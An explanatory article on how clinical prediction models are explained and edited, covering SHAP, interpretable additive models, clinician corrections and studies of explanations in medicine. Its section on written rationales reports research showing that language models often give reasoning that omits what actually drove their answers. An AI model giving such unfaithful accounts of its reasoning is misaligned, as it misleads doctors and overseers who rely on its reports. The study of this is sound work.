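A neural network has no separate age term to display, so developers have to construct its contributions afterwards. The best-known method is SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017. It adapts a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among its players. The players are now the inputs, and the winnings are the difference between this patient's risk estimate and a baseline. The contribution of input i is:

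φi = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of inputs, S is any group of inputs that leaves out i, including the empty group, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The term v(S) is the model's estimate using only the inputs in S, so the second bracket is the change in the estimate when i is added to S. The first bracket weights these changes so that every order in which the inputs could be added counts equally.

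Suppose a hypothetical model with two inputs, A and B, gives a risk of 10 percent with neither, 20 percent with A alone, 14 percent with B alone and 40 percent with both. A adds 10 points if it comes first and 26 if it comes after B, an average of 18. B adds 4 points if it comes first and 20 if it comes after A, an average of 12. The two averages sum to 30 points, the difference between the risk with neither input and the risk with both.

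| Question about the model | A | B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much does the input add on its own? | 10 | 4 | 14 |
| What does SHAP credit it with? | 18 | 12 | 30 |
| How much does the risk fall without it? | 26 | 20 | 46 |

The sums differ because 16 of the 30 points appear only when A and B occur together. SHAP gives 8 of those points to each input, but removing either input loses all 16.

This can affect whether a patient is admitted. Suppose B is an overdose that belongs in another patient's file, and the hospital admits anyone with a risk above 25 percent. The screen shows that B contributes 12 points, so a doctor might expect deleting it to lower the risk from 40 to 28 percent, still high enough for admission. Instead, the risk falls to 20 percent, which is below the threshold. The SHAP value is correct, but a displayed contribution isn't always the effect of removing the input.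 The same caution applies to an additive model with pair terms, because deleting an input also removes every pair term that includes it.

Most models need a value for every input, so SHAP programs usually replace an omitted input with values from other patients and average the results. The contributions therefore depend on which patients the developer chose for comparison. The number of groups also grows quickly with the number of inputs. Thirty inputs form more than a billion groups, so general-purpose versions of SHAP test a sample of them. A version called TreeSHAP uses a shortcut that works only for models made of decision trees.

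These numbers don't measure causes, because removing an input changes what the model receives but doesn't change the patient. An article by Think Global Health recommends SHAP and similar tools for suicide prevention, and suggests that once models identify the strongest predictors, such as unstable housing or missed appointments, policymakers can design programmes to address root causes. Better housing may well prevent suicides, but a large contribution from housing doesn't show that it would, just as the asthma term didn't show that asthma protects people from pneumonia.

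### When explanations disagree

Another popular method, LIME, makes many slightly altered copies of one patient's record, runs the opaque model on each, and fits a simple model to the results. SHAP and LIME can rank different inputs as most important for the same patient and the same estimate. Researchers call this the disagreement problem, and it can arise even when both methods are working correctly, since all three rows of the table above are correct answers to different questions. But a doctor who sees only one ranking can't tell whether another method would have produced a different one.

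Researchers can check these methods on an interpretable model, because they can see each input's true contribution. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026), in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, trained an explainable boosting machine on a survey of 442,067 Americans to identify people who had had a heart attack. They then used general-purpose explanation methods to rank its inputs by overall importance. SHAP put about 86 percent of pairs of inputs in the right order with 25 samples and about 94 percent with 500. LIME stayed at about 81 percent regardless of the number of samples, and its top ten inputs included only about six of the true top ten. These figures concern importance across the whole survey, so they don't show how accurate either method is for a single patient.

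Clinicians seem less worried than researchers when explanation methods disagree. *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with seven doctors and seven nurses in Australian intensive care. The interviewers showed them alerts from a model that predicts deterioration up to eight hours ahead, each with explanations from two methods. For one patient, the first method's main factor matched the vital sign that had set off the alarm, but none of the second method's factors did. The clinicians mostly didn't mind, provided the alert was accurate, and would examine the patient anyway.

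That attitude is sensible when an alert only brings someone to the bedside. But Rahman and colleagues deliberately chose cases in which the model was right, and the clinicians' tolerance depended on accuracy, which a doctor can't observe when the alert arrives. Several clinicians also preferred explanations that fitted what they already thought. One doctor favoured a method because "it fits with my ground truth". People who choose this way may pick the explanation that agrees with them over the one that best describes the model. Finding out whether explanations of any kind help clinicians catch errors requires experiments.

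### Rudin's case for interpretable models

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that developers should build interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones. Its main argument is that an explanation that matched an opaque model perfectly would make that model unnecessary, while one that doesn't match is wrong for some patients, and the doctor can't tell which.

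An explanation can also predict a model's output correctly and still be wrong about how the model works. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to its scores, found that race helped to predict them, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race at all, and that race may predict its scores only because it correlates with age and criminal history. COMPAS also needs more than 130 inputs. If people enter 1 percent of them wrongly, more than half of all assessments contain at least one error, and these errors are hard to notice because nobody can follow the calculation.

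Post hoc explanations are summaries, as Rudin says, but they can be useful. A developer who finds that a network relies heavily on which hospital took the X-ray has learned something important, even if the method gets the exact amount wrong. And a model can be interpretable in form but far too big to read. Caruana and colleagues also built an additive model of hospital readmission with more than 4,000 terms. For one high-risk patient, the four largest contributions came from the number of inpatient stays ever and in the past twelve, six and three months. Each looks modest, adding between 0.21 and 0.31 to the log-odds, but together they tripled the odds, and all four reflected how often this patient was in hospital. The display shows the calculation exactly, but a doctor who looked at only one term would underestimate how much that history mattered.

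### Is there a cost in accuracy?

Rudin's 2025 paper gives a reason why interpretable models can match opaque ones on tables of data. Many medical outcomes are noisy, meaning that one patient may die while another with an identical record lives. Noise limits how well any model can predict, so many different models do about equally well. If there are many good models, some are probably simple. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) concludes from this that interpretable models should be the default for many high-stakes decisions.

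The medical comparisons mostly support Rudin. Bosschieter and colleagues predicted four complications of pregnancy and tested their models at hospitals that had supplied none of the training data. The explainable boosting machine had an average AUC of 0.730, compared with 0.728 for the boosted-tree program XGBoost, 0.722 for a neural network and 0.713 for logistic regression. In the heart-attack survey by Bin Tareaf and colleagues, the boosting machine scored 0.843 and the best of nine other models scored 0.844. Those scores exclude two inputs that partly revealed the answer, an earlier diagnosis of angina or heart disease and a chest scan. With both included, every model scored about 0.05 higher, at roughly 0.89, a much larger difference than the 0.001 between those two models.

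The best evidence that interpretable models predict less accurately comes from a general benchmark. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 types of model, including the explainable boosting machine, on 51 datasets. Opaque methods did best. Neural networks pretrained on many other tables led on small datasets, and combinations of several different models predicted best overall. But *TabArena* ranked the models with the Elo system from chess, which counts wins and ignores their size, so some of these advantages may be too small to affect a patient.

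A doctor who acts on a predicted percentage also needs that percentage to be accurate, not just the ranking of patients. Ebrahim (2026), in *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction*, simulated patients whose true risks were known and tested three of the newest pretrained networks. In most scenarios, their estimates were no closer to the true risks than those of a carefully fitted logistic regression. But with only 200 training patients, a generalised additive model did worst, missing the true risk by 4 to 5 percentage points on average, compared with 2 to 4 for that logistic regression. Ebrahim tested a standard additive model with smooth curves, not a boosting machine. A hospital with a few hundred records should probably use straight lines rather than curves, which would be just as transparent.

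### Images and free text

The additive formula works only if each input means the same thing for every patient. Age does, but a pixel in a chest X-ray doesn't, because the same pixel may fall on a rib in one patient and on lung in the next. A doctor would learn nothing from a curve for that pixel, since the useful information is in the pattern that thousands of pixels form together.

Rudin adds that recognising objects in images involves little noise, because a picture of a chair always contains a chair. Complex neural networks can therefore offer a larger advantage with images than with tabular data. This reasoning applies better to detecting a fracture than to predicting from a scan who will die within a year, which is as noisy as any other forecast.

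For images, developers often use saliency maps, which highlight the areas that most affected the output. In Rudin's example, a photograph of a dog has almost the same map for "Siberian husky" as for "transverse flute". Similarly, a bright patch over a shadow on the lung shows a radiologist where to look, but not whether the network treats the shadow as a tumour or an old scar. Rudin believes developers can build some kinds of interpretability into image models without losing accuracy.

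Words have a similar problem, since "suicidal" means something different after "not". Fong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CHiRPE*, built a system that estimates the risk of psychosis from interview transcripts. They asked 28 clinical experts to rate the interpretability of several displays of its SHAP values from 1 to 5. A chart of individual words scored 2.18, while a chart that grouped the values by symptom, with a written summary, scored 4.32. Grouping words into symptoms gives clinicians units they can think about. But a separate language model wrote the summaries from passages that SHAP had picked out, and Fong and colleagues didn't test whether the summaries described the risk model's calculation accurately.

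### Written rationales

A language model can also write a rationale for its estimate, for example that a patient's risk is high because he has taken two overdoses and lives alone. It generates this text one piece at a time, like any other text, and its training favours answers that people find helpful and convincing. Ordinary training doesn't check whether the rationale matches the calculation that produced the estimate.

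In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced the internal steps the model Claude 3.5 Haiku used to add 36 and 59. One set of pathways estimated the size of the answer, while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it instead described the method taught in school, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1.

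Yanda Chen and colleagues, also at Anthropic, tested written reasoning on a larger scale in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They added hints to multiple-choice questions and examined the cases where a hint changed the model's answer. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 only 39 percent. In a clinic, the hint might be a referral letter that mentions depression. The model could follow the letter but write a rationale that cites only sleep and appetite. The doctor would then mistake the model's answer for an independent opinion.

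Newer models have replaced both of these and may have different rates, so developers who offer rationales need to measure these rates again for each model. A simple test is to change a fact that the rationale relies on and run the model again. If the rationale gives low oxygen as the reason for the estimate, but the estimate stays the same when the oxygen level is normal, the rationale is probably wrong. Language models can give different answers to the same question, so the tester should run each version several times. A change in the estimate shows that oxygen mattered, but not that the rest of the rationale is true.

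## What happens when a clinician changes a contribution?

The model estimated that the invented pneumonia patient had a 25 percent risk of dying, partly because it subtracted 0.40 from his log-odds of death because his record lists asthma. A doctor who doubts the estimate can intervene at five points. She can correct an input, such as by deleting another patient's asthma diagnosis from his record. If software has also read his chest X-ray and reported fluid around the lung, she can correct that intermediate finding. She can accept the asthma diagnosis but change the asthma term for him alone, or ask for the term to be changed for everyone. She can also override the estimate and admit him without changing the software.

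A wrong change to one patient's estimate can harm that patient, but a wrong change to the model affects everyone the hospital assesses until somebody notices. A hospital therefore has reason to let different people make these two kinds of change and to keep a different record of each.

| Change | Who should be able to make it | What the record should keep |
|---|---|---|
| Correct an input | Any clinician treating the patient | The old value, the new value and the evidence for it |
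| Correct an intermediate finding | A clinician trained to make that finding, such as a radiologist | The software's finding beside the clinician's |
| Change a term for one patient | The clinician responsible for the patient | Both estimates and the reason |
| Change the model for everyone | A team of clinicians and developers | A version number, the reason, and test results before and after |
| Override the output | The clinician responsible for the decision | The estimate, the decision and the reason |

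Changing a term for one patient is the hardest of these to justify, because the reason has to be specific to that patient. If a doctor thinks the asthma term is wrong in general, changing it case by case treats patients unequally, because a patient whose doctor is sceptical of the term gets a higher estimate than an identical patient whose doctor accepts it. When the records show that doctors keep removing the same term, the hospital should repair the model.

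### From 25 to 33 percent

If the doctor sets the asthma term to zero, the log-odds rise from −1.10 to −0.70 and the predicted risk rises from 25 to 33 percent. The patient is no sicker than before, but the prediction now means something different because it leaves out the asthma term.

The 25 percent applies if he gets the usual care, including the prompt treatment that earlier asthma patients received. A doctor deciding whether to admit him needs to know how he would do without that care, so she has good reason to remove the −0.40. Her reason is even stronger if he ignored his symptoms for a week and has already missed the prompt treatment.

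The same edit makes the model worse at predicting outcomes under usual care. If a well-calibrated model gives 1,000 patients with asthma a 25 percent risk of death, and hospitals go on treating them promptly, about 250 will die, but the edited model predicts about 330 deaths. A hospital that judged its performance by the edited figures would seem to have saved about 80 lives.

The 33 percent isn't the true risk without prompt treatment either. It assumes that asthma contributes zero, the average across all patients, whereas doctors believe that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. If the right contribution were +0.40, the risk would be 43 percent. The hospitals treated nearly all such patients promptly, so their data can't show which figure is correct. The software could reasonably display 25 percent as the risk with usual care and state that it has no estimate of the risk without that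 care.

### Counting the same thing twice

An additive model can have separate terms for facts that often occur together. Suppose a model divides the asthma effect between two terms, −0.25 for the diagnosis and −0.15 for an inhaler prescription. A doctor who sets only the diagnosis term to zero gets an estimate of 30 percent, instead of the 33 percent she would get by setting both to zero, because the inhaler term still lowers the estimate. If the developers deleted the diagnosis from the data and retrained the model, the inhaler term would probably become more negative and replace most of the diagnosis term's effect, which would make the fault harder to find.

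A doctor can also add something that the model has already counted. Say the patient is struggling for breath, and the doctor adds 0.50 for this, which raises his risk from 25 to 35 percent. But the model has already added 0.90 for low oxygen, which often accompanies breathlessness. If breathlessness adds only 0.10 beyond what the oxygen level shows, the right figure is 27 percent.

In *An Evaluation of the Doctor-Interpretability of Generalized Additive Models with Interactions*, Hegselmann, Volkert and colleagues (2020) encountered this problem in a model of deaths in intensive care. The model had one curve for the total score on the Glasgow Coma Scale, which measures consciousness, and separate curves for the scores that make up the total.

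### Changing the model for everyone

*Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) describes GAM Changer, a program for editing the curves of an additive model. Users can select part of a curve and flatten it, smooth it, make it rise steadily or set it to zero. The program immediately recalculates the model's accuracy, overall and for the patients the edit affects, and shows what else those patients have in common. It saves each edit with the time, an identifier and a note of the reason, so users can return to an earlier version.

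Wang and colleagues used it on the pneumonia model in which asthma looked protective. A machine-learning researcher made the edits while discussing them with a physician and two other researchers. They set the effect of asthma to zero, which they called conservative because asthma might actually increase the risk. They also noticed that predicted risk dropped sharply after age 100, to about the level of patients 30 years younger, so they raised it to match that of slightly younger patients. In a sample of 5,000, this second edit affected 28 people, disproportionately women, and changed two correct predictions of survival into incorrect predictions of death. Overall accuracy fell by only 0.0004, so a user who checked only that figure would hardly notice the harm to a small group.

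In a sepsis model based on 26,564 children, a physician removed dips in the temperature curve where a higher fever seemed less dangerous than a lower one. "Taking out unpredictable behaviors from a model to my mind is deeply safer," the physician said, imagining a child who died because his temperature was in one of the dips. The physician also raised the predicted risk for very low blood pressure readings, though many were probably measurement errors, reasoning that a false alarm is better than a missed case. Wang and colleagues say they might edit the other way for prostate cancer screening, where they consider false positives the greater danger.

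That blood pressure edit builds a value judgement into the risk estimate, and later doctors may mistake it for a fact about risk. A hospital that wants to miss fewer cases can instead act at a lower estimated risk, which leaves the estimates unchanged. Wang and colleagues admit that their safeguards can't stop someone from introducing bias or manipulating predictions. One data scientist who tried the program worried that "anyone behind the model can just add whatever relationship they want".

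Even well-meaning doctors may edit the same model differently. Hegselmann and colleagues showed 12 doctors at University Hospital Münster in Germany eight curves and grids from their model, half of them chosen because they contradicted medical knowledge. The doctors judged 83 percent of yes-or-no statements about them correctly, where guessing would average 50 percent. But their agreement on which curves and grids to exclude was close to chance, at 0.01 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some doctors accepted many curves and would have treated the model's output with caution, while others accepted only those that matched what they knew.

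Two senior physicians at the same hospital later reviewed an entire model with its developer. The model predicts which patients will return to intensive care or die within three days of leaving it, and it had 80 single-input curves and 5 grids for pairs of inputs. The team agreed beforehand on what would count as a problem, then spent four hours checking the model, about three minutes per curve or grid. They found problems in 33 of them and removed 18. Five of these were curves for a blood-clotting test that the hospital had measured differently since 2019, so patterns from older results no longer applied. The team also removed all five grids because they couldn't work out what the grids meant for patients.

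The model's AUC rose from 0.646 before the review to 0.680 after it. The improvement came from dropping the grids, since a version with all 80 curves and no grids had already scored 0.681. Removing the other 13 items made almost no difference to the AUC. This suggests that physicians can remove implausible curves without making predictions much worse, but it doesn't show that their choices made predictions better. The team also noticed that they tended to invent explanations for odd curves without clear evidence, and that they relied more on the model when they found a curve hard to interpret.

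A team can also correct the data and retrain the model instead of redrawing curves. In *Human-AI Co-design for Clinical Prediction Models* (Feng, Kothari and colleagues, 2026), an emergency physician, an analyst and three data scientists did this with a model of brain injury in children. An AI agent searched clinical notes for useful yes-or-no questions, and the team reviewed each version of the model. The first version had an AUC of 0.92, but one of its questions was about bleeding in the brain, which doctors usually discover only from the scan that the model is meant to help them decide whether to order. The team removed children who already had scan results from the data, and the AUC fell to 0.90. This change improved the model, but anyone judging by AUC alone would have reversed it.

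The team later found that the AUC was 0.93 at one hospital site but only 0.71 at the other, which had supplied a quarter of the patients. After they gave the two sites equal weight in training, the AUC at the second site rose to 0.80.

Another of the team's changes could do harm in other projects. When a normal coma score appeared to raise the risk of brain injury, the team began to require that each term raise or lower the estimated risk as a language model predicted on clinical grounds. In the pneumonia project, this rule would have excluded the asthma term, which was the clue that treatment had distorted the data.

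### Correcting an intermediate finding

Concept bottleneck models let clinicians correct the findings behind a diagnosis made from an image. One part of the model estimates whether the image shows each of a list of findings, such as an irregular margin or calcifications. Another part, often a simple formula, calculates the diagnosis from those findings. A radiologist who disagrees about the margin can change that finding, and the model recalculates the diagnosis. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) also describes editing the image itself, for example by enhancing faint dots on a photograph of skin until the software detects them. Correcting the finding is the better method in a clinic, because editing the image would mean tampering with the evidence.

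Most of the reported gains come from simulations in which researchers insert the true findings. Ma and Gilhuijs (2026), in *Less Annotation, More Interpretation*, did this with models for breast and lung images:

| Images | AUC before correction | AUC after correction | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast masses | 0.825 | 0.836 | 0.011 |
| Breast calcifications | 0.767 | 0.801 | 0.034 |
| Lung nodules | 0.764 | 0.903 | 0.139 |

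Ma and Gilhuijs call this an oracle analysis because it assumes that somebody already knows which findings are wrong. A real radiologist will miss some errors and change some findings that were right, so these gains are best read as upper limits. The lung result needs extra caution because radiologists' ratings supplied both the true diagnosis and nearly all the true findings. The gain may partly show that the raters were consistent with themselves.

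*NeRD* (2026) reports a similar test on skin images, in which inserting true findings raised accuracy from 80.8 to 85.8 percent. The researchers corrected only cases in which the model had got both the diagnosis and at least one finding wrong, so the test couldn't make a correct diagnosis wrong. Even so, about three-quarters of the wrong diagnoses stayed wrong.

Correcting one error can also make a diagnosis worse if that error was offsetting another. Suppose a cancerous lump has an irregular margin and no calcifications, but a model misses the irregular margin, which should add 1.0 to the log-odds, and falsely reports calcifications, which add 0.8. With a starting value of −0.5, the total is 0.3, or a 57 percent risk of cancer. A radiologist who removes only the false calcifications lowers the estimate to 38 percent, further from the truth. If she also corrects the margin, the estimate rises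 to 62 percent.

*TRACE* (2026) found something similar in a model that assesses how brain tumours respond to treatment. Correcting the most influential findings first quickly improved the model's results, but correcting more than two findings chosen at random made the results worse than with no correction. Many of the findings depend on one another, so correcting a tumour's size but not the percentage by which it has grown gives the model contradictory information.

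Lai, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Harm Misleads*, studied such failures in breast ultrasound. Expert readers had described each lump in six respects, including its shape and margin, and the researchers inserted these descriptions in every combination short of all six. They measured the model's error by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true diagnosis. Harm is the average amount by which corrections increased this error, counting corrections that didn't increase it as zero, and useful gain is the average amount by which they reduced it, counted in the same way. The two are related as follows:

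average error after correction = average error before + harm − useful gain

Some developers try to make corrections safer by training models to limit harm. Lai and colleagues compared a model trained on the average result of the possible corrections with one trained on the worst. In all 21 comparisons, training on the worst result reduced harm but reduced useful gain by more. In one set of images, harm fell by 0.039 and useful gain by 0.073, so the corrected predictions were less accurate overall. In a related experiment with photographs of birds, a penalty on harm left only 8.5 percent of the harm from single corrections, but also only 9.3 percent of the useful gain. A model that barely responds to corrections limits the damage from a radiologist's mistakes, but it also largely prevents her from improving its predictions.

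The 21 comparisons overlap because they share images and models. The ultrasound models also recognised the descriptions poorly, and better models might benefit more from correction. Lai and colleagues inserted the experts' descriptions themselves and didn't observe radiologists using the software. Still, a hospital that considers buying such a system should ask how much corrections help as well as how much they harm.

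*Beyond Explanation* (2026) describes a system that lets clinicians correct findings in a single case and also use corrections to retrain the part of the model that makes the diagnosis. Its developers present retraining at the point of care as an advantage. But a radiologist who wants to fix one scan could alter the next patient's diagnosis, so such retraining needs the same review as any other change that affects every patient.

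### Editing text and factors

A fixed list of findings leaves no room for an unexpected fact, and clinicians have wanted to add free-text context to OxSATS, the suicide-risk tool. *LLM Augmented Intervenable Multimodal Adaptor for Post-operative Complication Prediction* (Pandey, Jawade and colleagues, 2026) describes one way to do this. Its system, MIRACLE, estimates the risk of complications after lung cancer surgery. A language model writes a remark about the patient, which the surgeon can rewrite. The system then converts the new text into numbers and recalculates the risk.

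Pandey and colleagues developed MIRACLE with the records of 3,094 patients, but they report no test of whether surgeons' edits make its estimates more accurate. There is some reason to doubt that they do. Among 200 test patients, surgeons working without the system identified 45 percent of those who had complications, while versions of MIRACLE identified 71 to 74 percent at a similar rate of false alarms. The surgeons saw only clinical facts, while MIRACLE also used measurements from scans, but an edit based on a general impression could still make its estimate less accurate.

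Text also makes double counting hard to avoid. The language model writes its remark from the same 17 clinical facts that MIRACLE already uses, so a surgeon who stresses the patient's smoking may count it twice. She also cannot easily predict how far a sentence will move the estimate.

Editing a model's numerical weights gives more exact control than written instructions. *IDEA* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to build a list of yes-or-no factors, then fitted a formula much like logistic regression. Setting a factor's weight and its interactions to zero removed its influence on the formula. Telling language models in words to ignore the factor reduced its influence by only 6 to 43 percent. In a separate user study, experts who edited the weights corrected 38 percent of the system's errors, compared with 12 percent for equivalent written feedback to a language model.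 The tasks included loan decisions and everyday reasoning, not medicine, but the results suggest that a doctor who types "disregard the asthma" shouldn't assume a language model will do so.

People may also use their control to make a model agree with them. In *Editable XAI*, Chen, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested editable rules with 43 participants. Those who could edit the rules understood the AI better than those who could only read them, and brought it closer to their own views. In an earlier study by the same researchers, 14 university students wrote rules for predicting incomes, house prices and heart disease. Most preferred their own rules to suggested ones that were more accurate. "The more I focused on accuracy, like, the less I used logic," one explained. A doctor's agreement with a model she has edited is therefore weak evidence that the model is right.

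### Authority or the feeling of it?

A little control may make people more willing to use a model. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey tested this in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018) with 288 people in a university laboratory. Each participant used nine facts about each of 20 high-school students to predict how the student had ranked on a maths test, from 0 to 100, and could earn up to $5 for accuracy. The researchers offered participants a statistical model and told them truthfully that its predictions were off by 17.5 points on average.

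When participants had to accept the model's predictions unchanged or do without them, only 32 percent chose the model. When they could adjust each prediction by up to 10 points, 76 percent chose it, and when they could replace any 10 of the 20 predictions, 73 percent did. Participants who could change predictions also predicted more accurately, because more of them relied on the model. Those who could adjust by up to 10 points moved the predictions by fewer than 5 on average.

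In a later experiment, the size of the permitted adjustment did not affect people's willingness to use the model. In another, people with some control were more satisfied and more tolerant of the model's errors. They also predicted better over time with limited adjustments than with unlimited ones.

The participants in the main experiment weren't clinicians. Their average age was 22, they had no professional training in the task, and a bad guess cost them a dollar or two. A doctor has more reason to trust her own knowledge and more to fear from a mistake. A clinical version of the experiment would need doctors, patients with known outcomes, and enough wrong estimates to show whether the doctors' adjustments correct them.

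These results are encouraging for a hospital that wants doctors to use an accurate model. But if people are as satisfied with a tiny adjustment as with a large one, their satisfaction can't show that they have effective authority. Suppose a hospital admits pneumonia patients whose estimated risk is above 30 percent and lets doctors adjust the estimate by up to 3 percentage points. The doctor who distrusts the asthma term can raise an estimate of 25 percent to 28 percent, but the software still recommends sending the patient home. If she can also override the recommendation, her authority comes from the override, not the adjustment. The hospital could check how much the adjustment matters by counting how often it moves an estimate across the threshold and tracking those patients' outcomes.

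## Do explanations help clinicians catch a model's errors?

A doctor can correct a wrong contribution only if she notices it, and many studies of explanations don't measure whether doctors do. They often measure whether clinicians trust the model more or how often they follow its advice, but neither result shows whether clinicians made the right decisions.

Trust is an attitude, which researchers usually measure with a questionnaire. Acceptance is a behaviour, in which a clinician moves her own answer towards the model's. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (2025), measured it with a fraction called the weight of advice:

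weight of advice = (first estimate − final estimate) / (first estimate − model's estimate)

If a sonographer judges a pregnancy to be 200 days along, then settles on 215 after seeing the model's estimate of 220, her weight of advice is 0.75 because she moved three-quarters of the way to the model's estimate. The change makes her estimate more accurate if the true figure is 220, but less accurate if it is 195. Nicolson and colleagues therefore also measured appropriate reliance, which means moving towards the model's estimate when it is closer to the truth than the clinician's first estimate, and not moving towards it when it is further away.

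Overall accuracy can rise even when clinicians catch fewer errors. Suppose a model is right about 80 of 100 patients, and a doctor accepts 70 percent of both its correct and its incorrect advice. If an explanation raises both rates to 80 percent, she follows 8 more correct suggestions and 2 more incorrect ones. Her accuracy will probably improve, but she rejects only 4 of the model's 20 errors instead of 6. Researchers can detect this only if they include wrong advice and report those cases separately. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024), for example, covers only cases in which the advice was correct.

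### A biased model with visible faults

The best-known experiment with wrong advice appeared in *JAMA* in 2023. Sarah Jabbour of the University of Michigan and colleagues recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Participants read about patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be the cause. They judged two cases unaided, three with a standard model's predictions and three with those of a deliberately biased model, according to Physician's Weekly. The researchers randomly assigned 226 participants to see explanations with the predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone, The Hospitalist reports.

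With the standard model and its explanations, clinicians' diagnostic accuracy was 4.4 percentage points higher than without AI. The biased model lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, and explanations did not prevent this drop, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023). Yet the explanations highlighted irrelevant features that the biased model was using, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

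This is strong evidence that an accurate explanation of a faulty model isn't enough to protect patients. It is weaker evidence against lists of contributions, because a highlighted area on an X-ray may be harder to interpret than a line of text listing low bone density as a reason for suspecting pneumonia. The clinicians were also answering a survey, so they had less reason to be careful than they would with a real patient.

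### Explanations for doctors and for lay people

More recent experiments include explanations written by language models. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared four ways of presenting an AI's diagnosis of a skin condition. The simplest gave only the diagnosis and the AI's confidence in it. The others added a heat map of the important areas, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation from GPT-4V, a since-superseded OpenAI model. *Nature Medicine* published the final version in August 2026.

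In one experiment, 623 lay people each looked at 12 photographs and decided whether they showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. The AI was right about ten and wrong about two. With its help, average accuracy rose from 69.7 to 75.8 percent, but the gains and losses depended on the display:

| What lay people saw | Change when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong | Change overall |
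|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points | +4.8 points |
| Heat map added | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images added | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation added | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Written explanations produced the largest gains when the AI was right and the largest losses when it was wrong. They led to the highest overall accuracy because the AI was right five times out of six. If the effects stayed the same at other levels of AI accuracy, written explanations would beat the prediction alone whenever the AI was right more than about 58 percent of the time. A developer who looked only at overall accuracy would therefore choose the display that left lay people most vulnerable to the AI's mistakes.

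The written explanations rarely described features that weren't there, but they often cited ambiguous ones. For example, when the AI mistook an unusual but harmless mole for melanoma, the explanation mentioned that the mole's two halves had different shapes. Asymmetry is a recognised warning sign of melanoma, but some harmless moles are asymmetrical too, and a lay person has little way of knowing how much it matters.

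In the other experiment, 153 primary care physicians had the much harder task of naming up to three possible diagnoses from a photograph, without a medical history or examination. Unaided, their first diagnosis was right 11.5 percent of the time, and AI raised this by 21.5 points on average. The prediction alone helped most, adding 25.8 points, and the written explanation helped least, adding 17.7. This difference of 8.1 points could be due to chance, since the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 20.7 points worse with written explanations to 4.4 points better. The experiment provides no evidence that physicians are more accurate with written explanations than with the prediction alone, but it doesn't show that they are less accurate.

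Wrong advice hardly affected the physicians' accuracy, whichever display they saw. Xu and colleagues attribute this to expertise, but the physicians were right only about one time in nine, so their accuracy could not fall much. A comparison with 320 medical students is more informative because they did the same task. More of the students than the physicians were "deferential", meaning they answered correctly only when the AI was right.

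However, this measure also counts people as deferring when they just don't know the answer. Suppose the AI is wrong about two cases, and a physician has an 11.5 percent chance of diagnosing each one correctly by herself. She would get both wrong 78 percent of the time even if she never looked at the AI's answers.

Written explanations did help physicians judge their own accuracy. The correlation between their confidence and their accuracy was 0.49 with written explanations, compared with 0.08 without AI. A doctor who knows which of her diagnoses are doubtful can refer those patients to a dermatologist, which could prevent harm even if her own diagnoses are no more accurate.

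### Step-by-step explanations in radiology

An experiment with radiologists seems to contradict these results. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave each of 101 American radiologists 20 real cases, with a short description and at least one CT or MRI scan per case. They randomly assigned the radiologists to work without AI or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4, another superseded OpenAI model. The radiologists typed their own diagnoses instead of choosing from a list.

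| GPT-4's output | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | How often radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points | 25–31% |
| List of five possible diagnoses with reasons | 65% for the first on the list | 2.5 points | 63–80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

The 12.2-point gain combines the effect of the diagnosis with that of the explanation. A better test of the explanation is the difference between the step-by-step output and the nearly bare diagnosis, which was 7.2 points. But GPT-4 was also more accurate when asked to reason step by step, diagnosing 16 of the 20 cases correctly instead of 15, so some of the radiologists' advantage may have come from better advice.

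When Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for differences between the radiologists, such as experience, the advantage of step-by-step reasoning over the nearly bare diagnosis was 7.0 points and no longer statistically significant (P = 0.081). It remained significant when they adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct. In the cases where all three outputs were equally right or equally wrong, accuracy was 94.0 percent with step-by-step reasoning and 89.6 percent with the nearly bare diagnosis, but the difference was not significant. That check leaves out the cases where the choice of output could matter most. Step-by-step reasoning may well have helped, but the size of its benefit is uncertain.

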